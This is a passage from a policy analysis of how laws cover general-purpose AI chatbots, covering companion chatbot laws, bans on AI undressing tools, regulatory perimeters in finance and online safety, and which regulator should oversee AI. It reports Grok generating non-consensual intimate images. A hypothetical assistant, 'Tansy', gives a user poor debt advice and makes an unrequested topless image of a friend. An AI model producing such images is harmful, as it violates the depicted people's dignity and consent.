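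New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems *designed* to simulate a sustained human relationship and excludes those "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as efficiency or research. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT, because people do not use it only for productivity, while New York's might not. They want lawmakers to resolve the doubt by including general-purpose chatbots, which feature in several of the worst cases, including the death of Adam Raine, who had talked to ChatGPT at length while in acute distress. OpenAI's own figures suggest that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations each week.

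### What the companion laws miss

The three scholars, who work in law, psychology and information systems, compared the two American laws with an Australian industry code and OpenAI's own safety policies. They criticize the laws mainly for focusing on particular dangerous statements, when many of the harms build up over months. A companion might leave someone dependent on it and cut off from friends without ever writing a sentence that a filter would catch.

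Fraser and colleagues are also sceptical of notices. New York requires one at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, on the theory that people become attached because they forget they are talking to a machine. But research finds that users usually know this and become attached anyway. Fraser and colleagues would keep notices, which are cheap and may help some people, but they expect little from them. The same doubt applies to the FCA's disclaimers, although a disclaimer about redress at least tells people something many do not know.

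OpenAI's policies go further than the laws in addressing emotional reliance on the chatbot itself. They provide for moving a user in severe distress to a less emotive model or alerting a parent. However, OpenAI admits that it cannot detect distress reliably, and no regulator can hold it to its own policies.

The Australian code covers services that can generate or give access to restricted material, such as sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, whether or not they simulate friendship. A provider must assess the risk. If the risk is high, it must check users' ages, and if it is medium, it can choose between age checks and safeguards on what the model produces. Sites that distribute models, including Hugging Face, must require their customers to comply. Fines can reach A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues rate the code above the American laws because the regulator can demand reports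 and enforce it, whereas a bereaved family in California may have to pay for a lawsuit. However, one of them holds an honorary advisory position with the Australian regulator.

Their larger proposal is a general duty of care, which would require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. This would avoid many of the problems with exclusions, because a court would consider how a company had treated the people who relied on it. Companies would object that they could not know in advance what the duty required. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that similar pressure helped turn Britain's original idea of a broad duty into the detailed rules of the Online Safety Act.

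Most American law on AI companions comes from the states. In October 2025, California's governor signed SB 243, a companion chatbot law, but vetoed a stricter bill, the LEAD for Kids Act, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. He said its restrictions were so broad that they might stop minors from using such products at all. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, also in October, to ban AI companions for minors. In September, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. That inquiry could cover Meta's assistant as easily as Character.AI, because the commission's power to police unfair and deceptive practices does not depend on a definition of "companion".

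A federal law might also override some state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome and to draft legislation overriding some of them. The order said this legislation should spare state rules on child safety. That exemption would probably protect the parts of SB 243 about minors better than the parts that also protect adults.

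### Tools that undress people

Lawmakers have found it much easier to take a position on software that removes a stranger's clothes from a photograph than on chatbot advice and companionship, which can help or harm users. The Grok scandal made the subject urgent, and both the EU and Britain passed bans in 2026.

The EU put its ban in the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and Vergnolle notes that it took effect in the first week of December 2026. The version that negotiators agreed in May covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A company may not offer a system made for this purpose, or a general system that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent such images.

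The condition about safety measures lets the ban work on merged products. A law limited to dedicated "nudify" apps would miss Grok, which could undress people in images but also wrote jokes and answered questions about the news. A ban on every system able to produce such images would cover almost any capable image generator. A test based on safeguards falls between the two, but it leaves regulators and courts to decide how good the safeguards must be. If one request in a hundred thousand gets through, the company might have taken reasonable measures, but at the rate Conger and colleagues found on X, it plainly had not.

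Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another prohibition when it had not finished enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA) against X. The criticism is fair for X, which already had to assess the risks of adding Grok. It is weaker for Grok's own app, which may not be subject to the DSA's heaviest duties. The AI Act's ban applies to the AI system itself, so it covers the app, X and any other product that uses the same image generator.

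Britain used the criminal law. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes an offence of creating or distributing "nudification tools", defined as AI tools designed to generate fake intimate images. A separate offence covers developing or making available a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content. The Act also makes a company liable if a senior manager commits an offence within the scope of their authority, a principle that previously applied only to economic crimes.

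These two offences deal with different products. An app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs is plainly designed for that purpose. The maker of a general assistant could deny designing it for that purpose, and the chatbot offence would then be more useful to prosecutors, if it prohibits that kind of image. Neither offence depends on the categories in the Online Safety Act, so it should not matter whether anyone shares the picture. Earlier offences already covered people who request such images, and the new ones also cover suppliers.

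A criminal offence has drawbacks. Prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, usually after the harm has happened, and they cannot ask a company for a risk assessment before it launches a feature.

### What triggers each rule

The laws on advice, companionship and altered images use four kinds of trigger: the product's purpose, its design, what it can do and what it produces. Some laws combine two of these.

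| Rule | Main trigger | How a general-purpose assistant can stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| UK financial advice, as the FCA applies it | Purpose | Remain general, and earn nothing from specific recommendations |
| US medical-device law | Purpose, judged mainly by the maker's claims | Make no claim to treat a condition |
| New York's companion law | Design, with an exclusion for design and marketing | Show that it is primarily a tool for work or research |
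| California's SB 243 | Capability, with exclusions that depend on use | Lose the memory or the human manner, or limit its uses |
| Australia's code | Capability to produce restricted material | Very hard, though lower risk brings lighter duties |
| EU ban on undressing tools | Purpose, or a lack of safeguards against the output | Build reasonable safeguards |
| UK offence for undressing tools | Design | Avoid being made for that use |
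| UK chatbot offence | Output | Avoid generating the prohibited content |

A product's declared purpose is the legal trigger that a company can most easily predict and control. This trigger suits products that do one thing. A general-purpose assistant can perform a regulated function every day without anyone declaring that function its purpose, which is why most conversations about money and mood fall outside the older regimes.

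A legal test based on design has some of the same weakness, because a company that uses one model for many products can truthfully say it designed the model for all of them. But the test covers how a company built a product as well as how it described it, so internal documents about making a chatbot more affectionate could matter.

A strict capability test has the opposite fault. It would place all the best models under every regime, because they can discuss debt, console the lonely and alter a photograph. California avoids this with exclusions, and Australia by making the duties depend on risk. Both solutions bring back some of the uncertainty, but they require the company to show that its product is harmless, which seems better for a risk as grave as a child's suicide.

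Output is the only legal trigger that is completely unaffected when products merge. An intimate image made without consent is the same image wherever the generator sits. Output works less well as a trigger for laws on advice, because a recommendation that ruins one person may be sensible for another, and a regulator would have to know each person's circumstances to judge it. Outputs also vary between attempts. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, shows how this defeats a common type of law. More than 20 American states require age checks on websites where a substantial share of the content, usually a third, is pornographic. A chatbot has no stock of content to measure because it writes each reply on request.

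CSMaP also found that after Louisiana and other states passed their age-check laws, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the rules. All four triggers have a similar limit. Attaching a rule to a function stops companies from escaping it by moving the function into another app, but it does not stop users from choosing a supplier in another country or running an open model at home.

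### One conversation, three requests

Suppose a messaging app licenses Tansy, and a British user called Leila asks which of her two debts to pay first. She owes £3,000 on a credit card at 24% interest and £600 to her energy supplier, and she has £200 a month to spare.

Tansy calculates that the card costs her about £60 a month in interest and tells her to put the whole £200 towards it. The arithmetic is right, but the advice may be poor. Debt advisers usually treat energy arrears as a priority, because the supplier may be able to install a prepayment meter or, in some cases, cut her off.

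A British debt adviser needs authorisation to tell a borrower how to deal with a debt under a credit agreement. That covers Leila's card debt but probably not her energy arrears, which do not usually arise from a credit agreement, so a human adviser's answer would be only partly regulated. On the FCA's present view, all of Tansy's answer is outside the perimeter, because Leila is using a general-purpose chatbot. If the advice costs her money, she cannot take Tansy's maker to the Financial Ombudsman.

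Two changes to the app could alter this. The messaging company might add a "Money help" button that opens Tansy with instructions to advise on debts, which would make Tansy look like a tool built for debt advice. Or the company might take a commission for sending Leila to a lender that offers to combine her debts. Introducing borrowers to lenders is a separate regulated activity, so the company could need authorisation even if Tansy gave no advice.

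Leila then writes that she has felt hopeless for weeks and cannot sleep. Tansy recalls that she said something similar on Sunday and asks how her week has been.

If she lived in Los Angeles, this reply would be good evidence that Tansy is a companion chatbot under SB 243, since it shows Tansy sustaining a relationship across conversations. The operator would need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The operator's software would determine whether "hopeless" is enough to trigger that procedure, and missing a signal here could do far more damage than getting the order of her debts wrong. The messaging company and Tansy's maker might disagree about which of them is the operator. The messaging company is more likely to be, because it makes Tansy available to her, but only Tansy's maker can retrain the model.

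The FDA would probably have no role, because neither company says that Tansy treats depression, and a friendly question about someone's week is not a medical claim. If the app began advertising an evening "therapy mode", the same exchange could become part of a medical device, and offering that mode in Illinois could break state law.

Finally, Leila uploads two photographs. She asks Tansy to brighten one of herself for a job application, which none of these laws restricts. The other shows a colleague she is angry with, and she asks Tansy to remove the woman's clothes.

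Here the law no longer depends on the assistant's label. In Britain, Leila commits an offence by requesting the image without her colleague's consent. If Tansy makes it, the companies behind Tansy may face the new chatbot offence. If they offer Tansy in the EU without a necessary safeguard, they could breach the AI Act and face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. If Tansy refuses, the companies have done much of what these laws require, and they need not decide whether Tansy is a photo editor, a companion or a messaging feature.

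## How perimeters have been extended and what followed

Leila's question about her debts is outside the FCA's perimeter, and it will stay there unless someone with the legal power to change the perimeter does so. Lawmakers and regulators have extended perimeters in at least four ways: adding activities to a list, designating firms by name, redefining a service, and refusing to approve rules that new technology had overtaken. Past cases suggest how long people wait between a clear warning and a binding duty, and what companies do next.

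### Adding an activity to a list: buy now, pay later

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives British ministers a delegated power to extend the regulatory perimeter without a new Act. The Treasury can add an activity to the regulated list by order, and the FCA then writes the rules for it. Parliament votes on the order but cannot amend it.

The Treasury extended the regulatory perimeter to cover buy-now-pay-later credit. A shopper might buy a £60 pair of shoes and pay in three interest-free instalments of £20. A lender such as Klarna pays the shop, and earns its money from the shop and usually from late fees. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 exempted interest-free loans like this if the borrower repaid them within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments.

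In September 2020 the FCA's board asked Christopher Woolard, its former interim chief executive, to review the market for unsecured credit. He thought the problem was urgent, so he wrote to the Treasury before the review came out. Woolard (2021), in *Letter from Chris Woolard to Economic Secretary*, explained that the exemption was mainly for businesses that let customers defer an invoice, and that nobody had intended it for retail lending on this scale.

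The number of transactions had more than tripled during 2020. A typical purchase was only £65 to £75, but a person could use several lenders and build up about £1,000 of debt that credit reference agencies could not see. At one major bank, more than a tenth of the customers who used these lenders in November 2020 were already behind on other debts. Many borrowers did not think of the product as credit and wrongly assumed they could complain to the Financial Ombudsman. People now make a similar mistake when they ask chatbots about money.

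*The Woolard Review* (2021), which the FCA published on 2 February, recommended urgently bringing these loans inside the perimeter. Rightsnet (2021) reported that the government agreed the same day.

Borrowers then waited five years and five months for regulation to begin. The Treasury consulted in 2021 and published a draft order in early 2023, but did not complete it before the 2024 election. The new government consulted again and made the order on 14 July 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PS26/1* (2026), the FCA consulted on its rules that summer, published them in February 2026 and began regulating on 15 July 2026, a year after the order was made.

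The buy now, pay later market grew from about £60 million in 2017 to £2.7 billion when Woolard reported, according to Money Age's *FCA confirms recommendations for unsecured credit market*. A&O Shearman's *Buy now, pay later—the final furlong* (2026) notes that it had passed £13 billion by 2024. The rules therefore arrived in a market nearly five times as large as the one that prompted the warning. Loans taken out before July 2026 remain exempt.

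Some of the care was justified, because clinics and sports clubs used the same exemption to let people pay in stages, and Woolard did not want to turn them into regulated lenders. The solution was to base the scope test on who lends. The FCA's *Regulating Buy Now Pay Later (BNPL)* explains that a loan is regulated if the lender and the seller are different. A lender cannot avoid regulation by arranging with a shop to become the legal seller of the goods.

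However, a shop that gives its own customers time to pay stays outside the regulatory perimeter. The customer may owe the same amount on the same terms, but does not get the protection because the seller is also the lender. A large retailer now has a reason to replace Klarna with its own interest-free credit. By the tests from finance, a rush to do so soon after July 2026 would look like arbitrage.

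The FCA expected the regulation of buy now, pay later to cost lenders about £1.4 billion, according to *A £3bn reckoning that will reshape buy now, pay later* (Norman, 2026). Most of that, £929 million, is profit lost because stricter checks on borrowers mean fewer loans. Another £243 million is lost late fees, and £204 million is the direct cost of compliance. Some of these losses are intended, since a lender that checks whether people can afford to repay will collect fewer late fees.

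The biggest lenders welcomed regulation. They could spread the cost of compliance over millions of customers, and FCA approval may make those customers trust them more. Fifteen firms, including Clearpay and several credit unions, registered to continue under temporary permission. Others already held the permission they needed.

### A power to bring chatbots into the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act already let ministers add to the offences it covers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* went much further by inserting section 216A, under which the technology secretary may amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act by regulations. The purpose must be to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit the Act's priority offences. Regulations could:

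- impose on AI services the illegal content duties that social networks and search engines have, or similar ones;
- rewrite definitions, including the provisions on bots and automated tools that make Grok's public replies hard to classify;
- exempt some kinds of AI service, or set a threshold for coverage;
- give Ofcom the power to investigate and fine AI services, and to write a code of practice for them.

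An "AI service" is any internet service with a part that can generate AI content, even if that part is a tiny share of the service. A shop with a customer-service bot would qualify unless ministers exempted it. The power also sets aside the requirement that illegal content on a social network be user-generated. Ministers could therefore use it to cover a picture that someone makes in the Grok app and never posts.

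Section 216A gives ministers a broader power than the Treasury has in finance. The Treasury decides what is regulated, but the FCA writes most of the duties. Under section 216A, a minister can change the scope test, the duties and the regulator's powers in a single set of regulations.

The government introduced the power on 2 March 2026, seven weeks after Ofcom opened its investigation into X. In their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Home Office and two other departments argued that they could not yet put detailed duties in the bill because they had not gathered the evidence. They said chatbots work differently from social networks and might need their own duties. A power would let ministers consult first and then act without waiting for another suitable bill.

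In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, the lawyer Lauro Fava accepted part of this. He said the existing rules were designed for social media and search, so simply extending them to chatbots might not work. That is consistent with the problems over risk assessments and takedown duties in the Grok case. But he also thought another set of tailored rules would complicate an Act that was already too prescriptive.

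Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, pointed out that MPs would only be able to accept or reject the rules, not amend them. In *Round 2* (2026), he warned that the power to make the rules was wide enough to create new criminal offences and suggested ruling that out. The final Act contains no such exclusion.

Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can strike down regulations that go beyond the power they were made under. England and Fox (2026) of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, concluded in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* that putting the core of a policy into regulations exposes all of it to legal challenge. For example, if ministers required chatbots to limit features that make users emotionally dependent, a company could argue that dependence is not illegal content, and a lawsuit might delay the rule for longer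 than passing a bill would have taken.

England and Fox also dispute the claim about speed, since Parliament can pass a short bill in weeks. The government's timetable partly supports them. The power became law at the end of April 2026, but the consultation on how to use it began only on 8 December. A minister who had consulted first could have presented a finished bill in early 2027, though the government would still have had to find parliamentary time for it and win the votes on every amendment.

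Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Online Safety Act, objected that the power was both too broad and too narrow. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports her estimate that the changes amounted to a third of the Act. She called the result "a partial solution" because ministers had put the changes in a crime bill, which limited them to illegal activity, while many problems with chatbots involve mental health and addiction.

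A chatbot may be producing illegal content if it encourages a teenager to kill himself, but probably not if it slowly replaces his friends, and section 216A gives ministers no power over the second case. Fraser and colleagues found a similar weakness in American companion laws.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who founded the children's charity 5Rights, made the same complaint on 18 March. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, she also objected that the amendment did not define a chatbot or set a deadline. Officials had told her that they meant to narrow the scope later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. A family whose child was harmed would have no one to go to for help, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person.

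Kidron wanted criminal offences instead. One would have applied to anyone who supplied a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism, or who supplied one without assessing that risk. In the Commons in April, the minister Sarah Jones replied that regulation would work better than criminal law, partly because it could bind foreign companies. According to Parallel Parliament, she said Kidron's amendments would also have missed image generators and AI toys. The government agreed to report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026.

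Another law may achieve some of what Kidron and Woods wanted. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* notes that the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 passed at the same time. The Act lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features, and England and Fox think these could include generative AI. Ministers could use it to keep children away from companion chatbots, but it would not protect adults who depend on them.

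DCMS is consulting on which services the regulations should cover and what those services should have to do. The questions extend to image, video and audio generators and to tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

Enforcement would probably come later still. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that the regulator had spent a year and a half writing codes for the Online Safety Act. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said Ofcom cannot judge a company's response without a code to measure it against. If chatbots need a new code, the first case under the new duties could come well into 2028.

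### Designating firms: AIG, MetLife and two others

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG to stop it collapsing. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, but another part of the group had sold protection against losses on mortgage investments and could not meet its obligations when those investments fell in value. No regulator had a good view of the whole company.

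In 2010 Congress gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council the power to designate nonbank financial firms for Federal Reserve supervision. The council spent two years on its rules and guidance. In July 2013, nearly five years after the government rescued AIG, it designated AIG and the lender GE Capital. It designated the insurers Prudential and MetLife over the next year and a half.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled its designation for three reasons. The council had broken its own guidance by assuming that MetLife was in distress without assessing how likely that was. It had not properly estimated the losses that MetLife's failure would cause to others. It had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in January 2018 after a change of administration.

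The council released the other three firms itself. GE Capital had sold much of its business, more than halved its assets and reduced its short-term borrowing. That looks like a success for designation, because the firm won its release by removing most of the risk. Prudential is a less clear success, because it had more assets when it lost its designation in 2018 than when it received it. The Federal Reserve had begun work on capital standards for designated insurers in 2016 but had not finished them when the last insurer left, so the insurers never faced the main duty that designation was supposed to bring.

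In its 2019 guidance, the council put activities ahead of firms and adopted two of Collyer's points. It would estimate how likely a company was to get into trouble, and would designate the company only if the benefits justified the costs. The council removed both tests in its 2023 guidance, and in 2026 it proposed putting activities first again.

When an authority uses its judgment to designate a company, the company can contest every step of that judgment. The Digital Services Act's user threshold leaves companies less to contest. They can dispute the count, as Zalando did, but the Commission does not have to prove that a service is dangerous. A law that designated AI developers by the risk they pose would be more precise than one that used spending or user numbers, but litigation over it would probably last longer.

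### Redefining the service: Skype, Gmail and messaging apps

EU telecoms law used to apply to any paid service that consisted "wholly or mainly" of carrying signals over communications networks. Legislators wrote that test in 2002 for telephone companies. Within a decade, people were making calls and sending messages through software companies that owned no telephone lines.

National regulators tried to stretch the old definition. In 2012 Germany's regulator decided that Gmail was a telecoms service and that Google should have registered it. Belgium's regulator fined Skype for failing to register SkypeOut, a feature that let people call ordinary phone numbers from a computer. Both companies went to court, and the EU's Court of Justice decided the cases eight days apart in June 2019.

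The law covered SkypeOut because Skype charged for the calls and had contracts with telephone companies to connect them, which made it responsible to its customers for carrying the signal. Google's servers break Gmail messages into packets and send them onto the internet, but the court held that this was not enough to bring Gmail under the law, because internet providers do most of the carrying.

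Telecoms rules could therefore cover some uses of the same software and not others. A Skype user who called a friend's mobile was using a telecoms service, but the ruling did not settle whether the same was true of a call to the friend's computer. The test depended on who carried the signal, which few users would know or care about. In British law, whether a chatbot is regulated can similarly depend on whether it searches the web.

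Legislators had already replaced the test by the time of the rulings. The European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in December 2018, added a category for services that let a limited number of people exchange messages directly, with the participants choosing who receives them. The category covers WhatsApp and Gmail because of what they do for users. The Code treats services that connect to ordinary phone numbers more strictly than those that don't, so messaging apps need no authorisation, though they must keep their services secure. The category excludes messaging that is only a minor feature of another product, such as the chat in a game.

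Member states had until 21 December 2020 to put the Code into national law, more than eight years after the German decision on Gmail. Most missed the deadline, and the Commission opened proceedings against 24 of them.

The new definition led Facebook to stop scanning messages in the EU for images of child abuse, an effect that most people had not expected in 2018. The EU's rules on the confidentiality of communications borrow their definition of a communications service from telecoms law, so they began to cover messaging apps and webmail when the Code took effect. They contained no exception for voluntary scanning. Legislators passed a temporary exemption in July 2021 and later extended it.

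Ministers could cause similar unintended effects with section 216A. If they changed the Online Safety Act's definition of a user to include chatbots, every duty that depends on what users do would change too. Adding a separate duty for AI services would be less elegant but safer.

A new definition also has to account for later products. The Code describes an exchange between people, but a model writes Meta AI's side of a WhatsApp conversation. It is therefore debatable whether a private chat with the assistant counts, even though the Code was written to cover apps like WhatsApp.

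### Refusing an outdated code: search engines in Australia

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry groups draft codes for eight parts of the internet industry. A code becomes binding if the eSafety Commissioner registers it. If a draft does not protect the public well enough, the Commissioner can reject it and write a binding standard instead.

The draft code for search engines covered the worst material in search results, such as child abuse images, but not material that a search engine might generate itself. While the industry was finishing the draft, Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023, and Google announced AI answers for its search engine in May. On 1 June the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered five other codes but held back the search code because generative AI had made it out of date, and asked for a new version.

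The industry produced a revised code within months. Inman Grant registered it in September 2023, and it took effect in March 2024, 13 months after the new Bing launched. It requires search engines to keep child abuse material out of results and to prevent their AI features from generating it.

The code covered AI inside a search engine but not a standalone chatbot. For standalone chatbots, Inman Grant relied on standards she wrote to replace two draft codes she had rejected in June 2023. The standards came into force in December 2024. One of them applies to "designated internet services", a catch-all category for websites and apps that do not fit elsewhere. The category includes generative AI services and sites that distribute models. The companion chatbot rules that Fraser and colleagues praised came from a second round of codes, which took effect for most services in March 2026.

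The catch-all category matters more than the refusal because it still covers a chatbot that is removed from a search engine in Australia. Inman Grant therefore only had to argue about which duties applied. In 2025 her office used the standard against a British company whose websites digitally undressed people in photographs, and the company withdrew the sites from Australia. Ofcom had no equivalent category for Grok's app.

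Luck also helped, because a regulator can refuse a code only while it is still a draft. If the industry had finished a year earlier, the Commissioner would have had to reopen a binding code that did not cover generative AI. The drafting process also relies on companies whose interests differ from the regulator's, which is one reason two of the eight drafts failed.

### Watching the line before a scandal

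Each of these extensions began when someone noticed that a product was outside the perimeter and should have been inside it. Since 2019 the FCA has routinely identified such gaps in published reports on its perimeter. The reports describe harms that the FCA sees but can address only partly or not at all, and explain whether a change would need legislation. The FCA's chief executive discusses the issues with a Treasury minister, and the Treasury publishes a record of the meeting.

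The March 2026 report covered general-purpose chatbots before any known scandal about their financial advice. That gives ministers a choice they would not have had with buy-now-pay-later credit in 2017, when the market was small. It also puts the problem on public record, so a minister who does nothing cannot later claim that nobody raised it.

The reports cannot make a minister act. Woolard's warning was more forceful than anything in a routine report, and the FCA called the case for regulation "strong and pressing", but regulation still took more than five years. A regulator may also be reluctant to publish a list of gaps in its remit, because companies looking for gaps to exploit could use it. The FCA has some interest in a wider perimeter, though its caution about taking on general-purpose chatbots suggests that it does not always want one.

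Ofcom publishes no regular equivalent, and Hall observed that it seems to see its job as implementing rules, not arguing for changes in the law. The debate on chatbots showed the drawback of this. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* records that in late 2025 the chair of a Commons committee complained that MPs had heard conflicting evidence from ministers and Ofcom on whether the Online Safety Act covered generative AI. On 10 December Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI and online safety, asked MPs to point out any gaps (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act’s gaps*). Ofcom published its test for chatbots eight days later, just before the Grok scandal.

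An annual report might have set out the same conditions in 2024, when Ofcom first wrote to companies about chatbots. It would not have stopped xAI from adding an image editor to X, but ministers could have consulted on a change before the scandal, and section 216A might not have needed to be so broad.

### Comparing the delays

| Case | Warning | Legal tool | Wait for binding duties | What followed |
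|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now, pay later (UK) | Woolard's review, February 2021 | Treasury order | 5 years 5 months | Market nearly five times larger; shops' own credit still outside |
| Standalone chatbots (UK) | Ofcom's statement, December 2025 | Regulations under section 216A | Over a year so far | Consultation open until January 2027 |
| Large non-bank firms (US) | AIG's rescue, September 2008 | Designation | 4 years 10 months until the first designations | One lost in court, three released by 2018 |
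| Messaging and webmail (EU) | German decision on Gmail, July 2012 | New definition | 8 years 5 months, longer in most countries | Confidentiality rules disrupted scanning for child abuse images |
| AI in search engines (Australia) | New Bing, February 2023 | Refusal to register a code | 13 months | Later rules covered standalone chatbots |

These figures depend on the starting dates chosen. One could date the British warning about chatbots to Ofcom's 2024 letter, or the American warning to well before AIG failed. The differences would remain with those dates, but they do not prove that one legal tool is faster than another.

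Australia changed a few duties for a handful of search engines that were already inside its perimeter. Britain had to license a whole lending industry and decide which parts of an old consumer credit law should apply to it. The Treasury's power was more than twenty years old when Woolard wrote, so a lack of legal power cannot explain the delay. Ministers still had to decide whom to include and keep the subject on the agenda through changes of government. Section 216A removes the need for a new Act, but ministers would still have to do both.

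The Online Safety Act's history also shows a limit of a popular remedy, writing laws as broad principles. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister who began the work that led to the Act, told a Lords committee in November 2026 that any list of dos and don'ts for online platforms is out of date almost as soon as it is finished. Woods agreed that principles last longer (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Both were talking about duties, but the gap for chatbots came from the Act's scope test, a short list of service types. A broad duty does not help someone using a service that isn't on the list. Australia avoided this gap by adding a catch-all category to its list.

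In all five cases, somebody eventually tried to extend the perimeter. The cases leave out warnings that ministers ignored or that turned out to be wrong, so the typical wait after a warning could be much longer than in these five. None of the cases shows that fewer people were harmed. British lenders have been under the new rules for only five months, and no crisis tested the Federal Reserve's supervision of designated insurers before it ended.

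Being inside a perimeter may change less than people expect. The Lords committee's chair cited Ofcom research showing no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Online Safety Act's duties to protect them began. Wright suggested that online harms might be multiplying as fast as the rules reduce them, and thought Ofcom could use the Act more forcefully. If so, ministers who add chatbots to the Act will also have to consider whether Ofcom can enforce the existing duties.

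## Who should have jurisdiction over a new capability

If ministers add chatbots to the Online Safety Act, Ofcom will supervise them, simply because it enforces the rest of the Act. Lawmakers could instead choose a supervisor on its merits. The main candidates are the existing regulators working together, a new AI regulator, the authority that already supervises the host service, and a general consumer-protection body.

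One example can test all of them. Five adult friends are planning a holiday in a group chat on a messaging app that has licensed Tansy. Dan is £2,000 short and asks Tansy how to pay his share. Tansy recommends a loan from a named lender, which pays the messaging company a commission for each new borrower. Another friend then asks for a picture of the five of them on the beach. Tansy makes one from their profile photographs and posts it to the group, but the picture shows one of the friends, Priya, topless, which nobody asked for.

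### Existing regulators that coordinate

Britain spreads responsibility for AI across its existing regulators. In 2024 the government chose thirteen to take "strategic approaches" to AI, according to Lord Holmes, a peer who would prefer a single authority. Four that deal with digital services cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed in July 2020. The forum lets them share knowledge and run joint projects, but it has no enforcement powers of its own.

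All four members could take an interest in the holiday chat:

- The FCA could ask whether the messaging company needs authorisation, because introducing borrowers to lenders for a commission is a regulated activity.
- Ofcom could ask how the company assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images, though lawyers could argue, as with Grok's public replies, about whether a picture from the service's own bot is user-generated content.
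- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could examine how Tansy used Priya's photograph and what Dan said about his finances.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law, could act if the app hid the commission.

The best argument for this model is that a bad loan is primarily a credit problem, even when AI is involved. The FCA knows how borrowers get into trouble, and it can hold Tansy to the standard it applies to a human broker. Regulators can also start at once, without waiting for Parliament to legislate.

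At a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in February 2026, Ofcom's Andrew Breeze said that if AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, governments would normally leave it to the sectors where its effects are most acute, but if it is more like medicines, it may need something more specific. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said AI covers everything from facial recognition to ChatGPT, and wanted the government to start by giving existing regulators enough money to work together. Computer Weekly reported that the regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator.

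However, cooperation between regulators cannot help when none of them has the necessary power. Breeze told the committee that nothing outside every regulator's remit came immediately to mind, though some products fell at the "fuzzy, grey edge" of Ofcom's perimeter. The day before, Ofcom had announced that it could not investigate the illegal images people made in the standalone Grok service.

Some regulators also have far less capacity than others. Ofcom has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Stephenson's commission, which is not a member of the DRCF, had the same £17.1 million budget in early 2026 as in 2012. Stephenson noted that live facial recognition came into use in 2016 but the government was only now looking at how to regulate it.

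### Ofcom and the ICO on the Grok case

The Grok images led two DRCF members to open investigations. Ofcom began investigating X in January 2026, and the ICO began investigating both X and xAI on 3 February. According to Ofcom, the ICO is examining both the development and deployment of Grok, and will ask whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently and built in safeguards against harmful images.

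| | Ofcom | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under investigation | X | X and xAI |
| Main question | Did X assess and reduce the risk, and remove illegal images quickly? | Did the companies handle personal data lawfully and build in safeguards? |
| A real woman's photograph, altered in the Grok app and never posted | Outside the illegal content duties | Inside, because her photograph is personal data |
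| A sexual image of an invented child, posted on X by a user | Inside | Mostly outside, unless real people's data went into making it |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

The ICO's investigation covers much of what Ofcom's leaves out. Data protection law did not require the ICO to decide whether the Grok app was a social network or a search engine. The best evidence for the coordination model in the Grok case is that a second regulator could pursue the same company over the app without a change in the law.

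Data protection enforcement by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is only a partial substitute for safety regulation. The ICO asks whether a company had the right to use someone's photograph, which is a narrower question than whether its product is safe. Data protection law also does not cover an AI-generated sexual image of a child who does not exist, even though possessing the image is a crime.

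The two investigations also overlap. Breeze told the same hearing that one ground of Ofcom's case was whether X took proper account of people's privacy, which is the ICO's main subject. X must therefore answer privacy questions from two regulators under two laws, and the regulators could reach different conclusions. They share an office and say they work closely together, so they are unlikely to contradict each other openly, but duplicated work for them and for X is harder to avoid.

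### One regulator for AI

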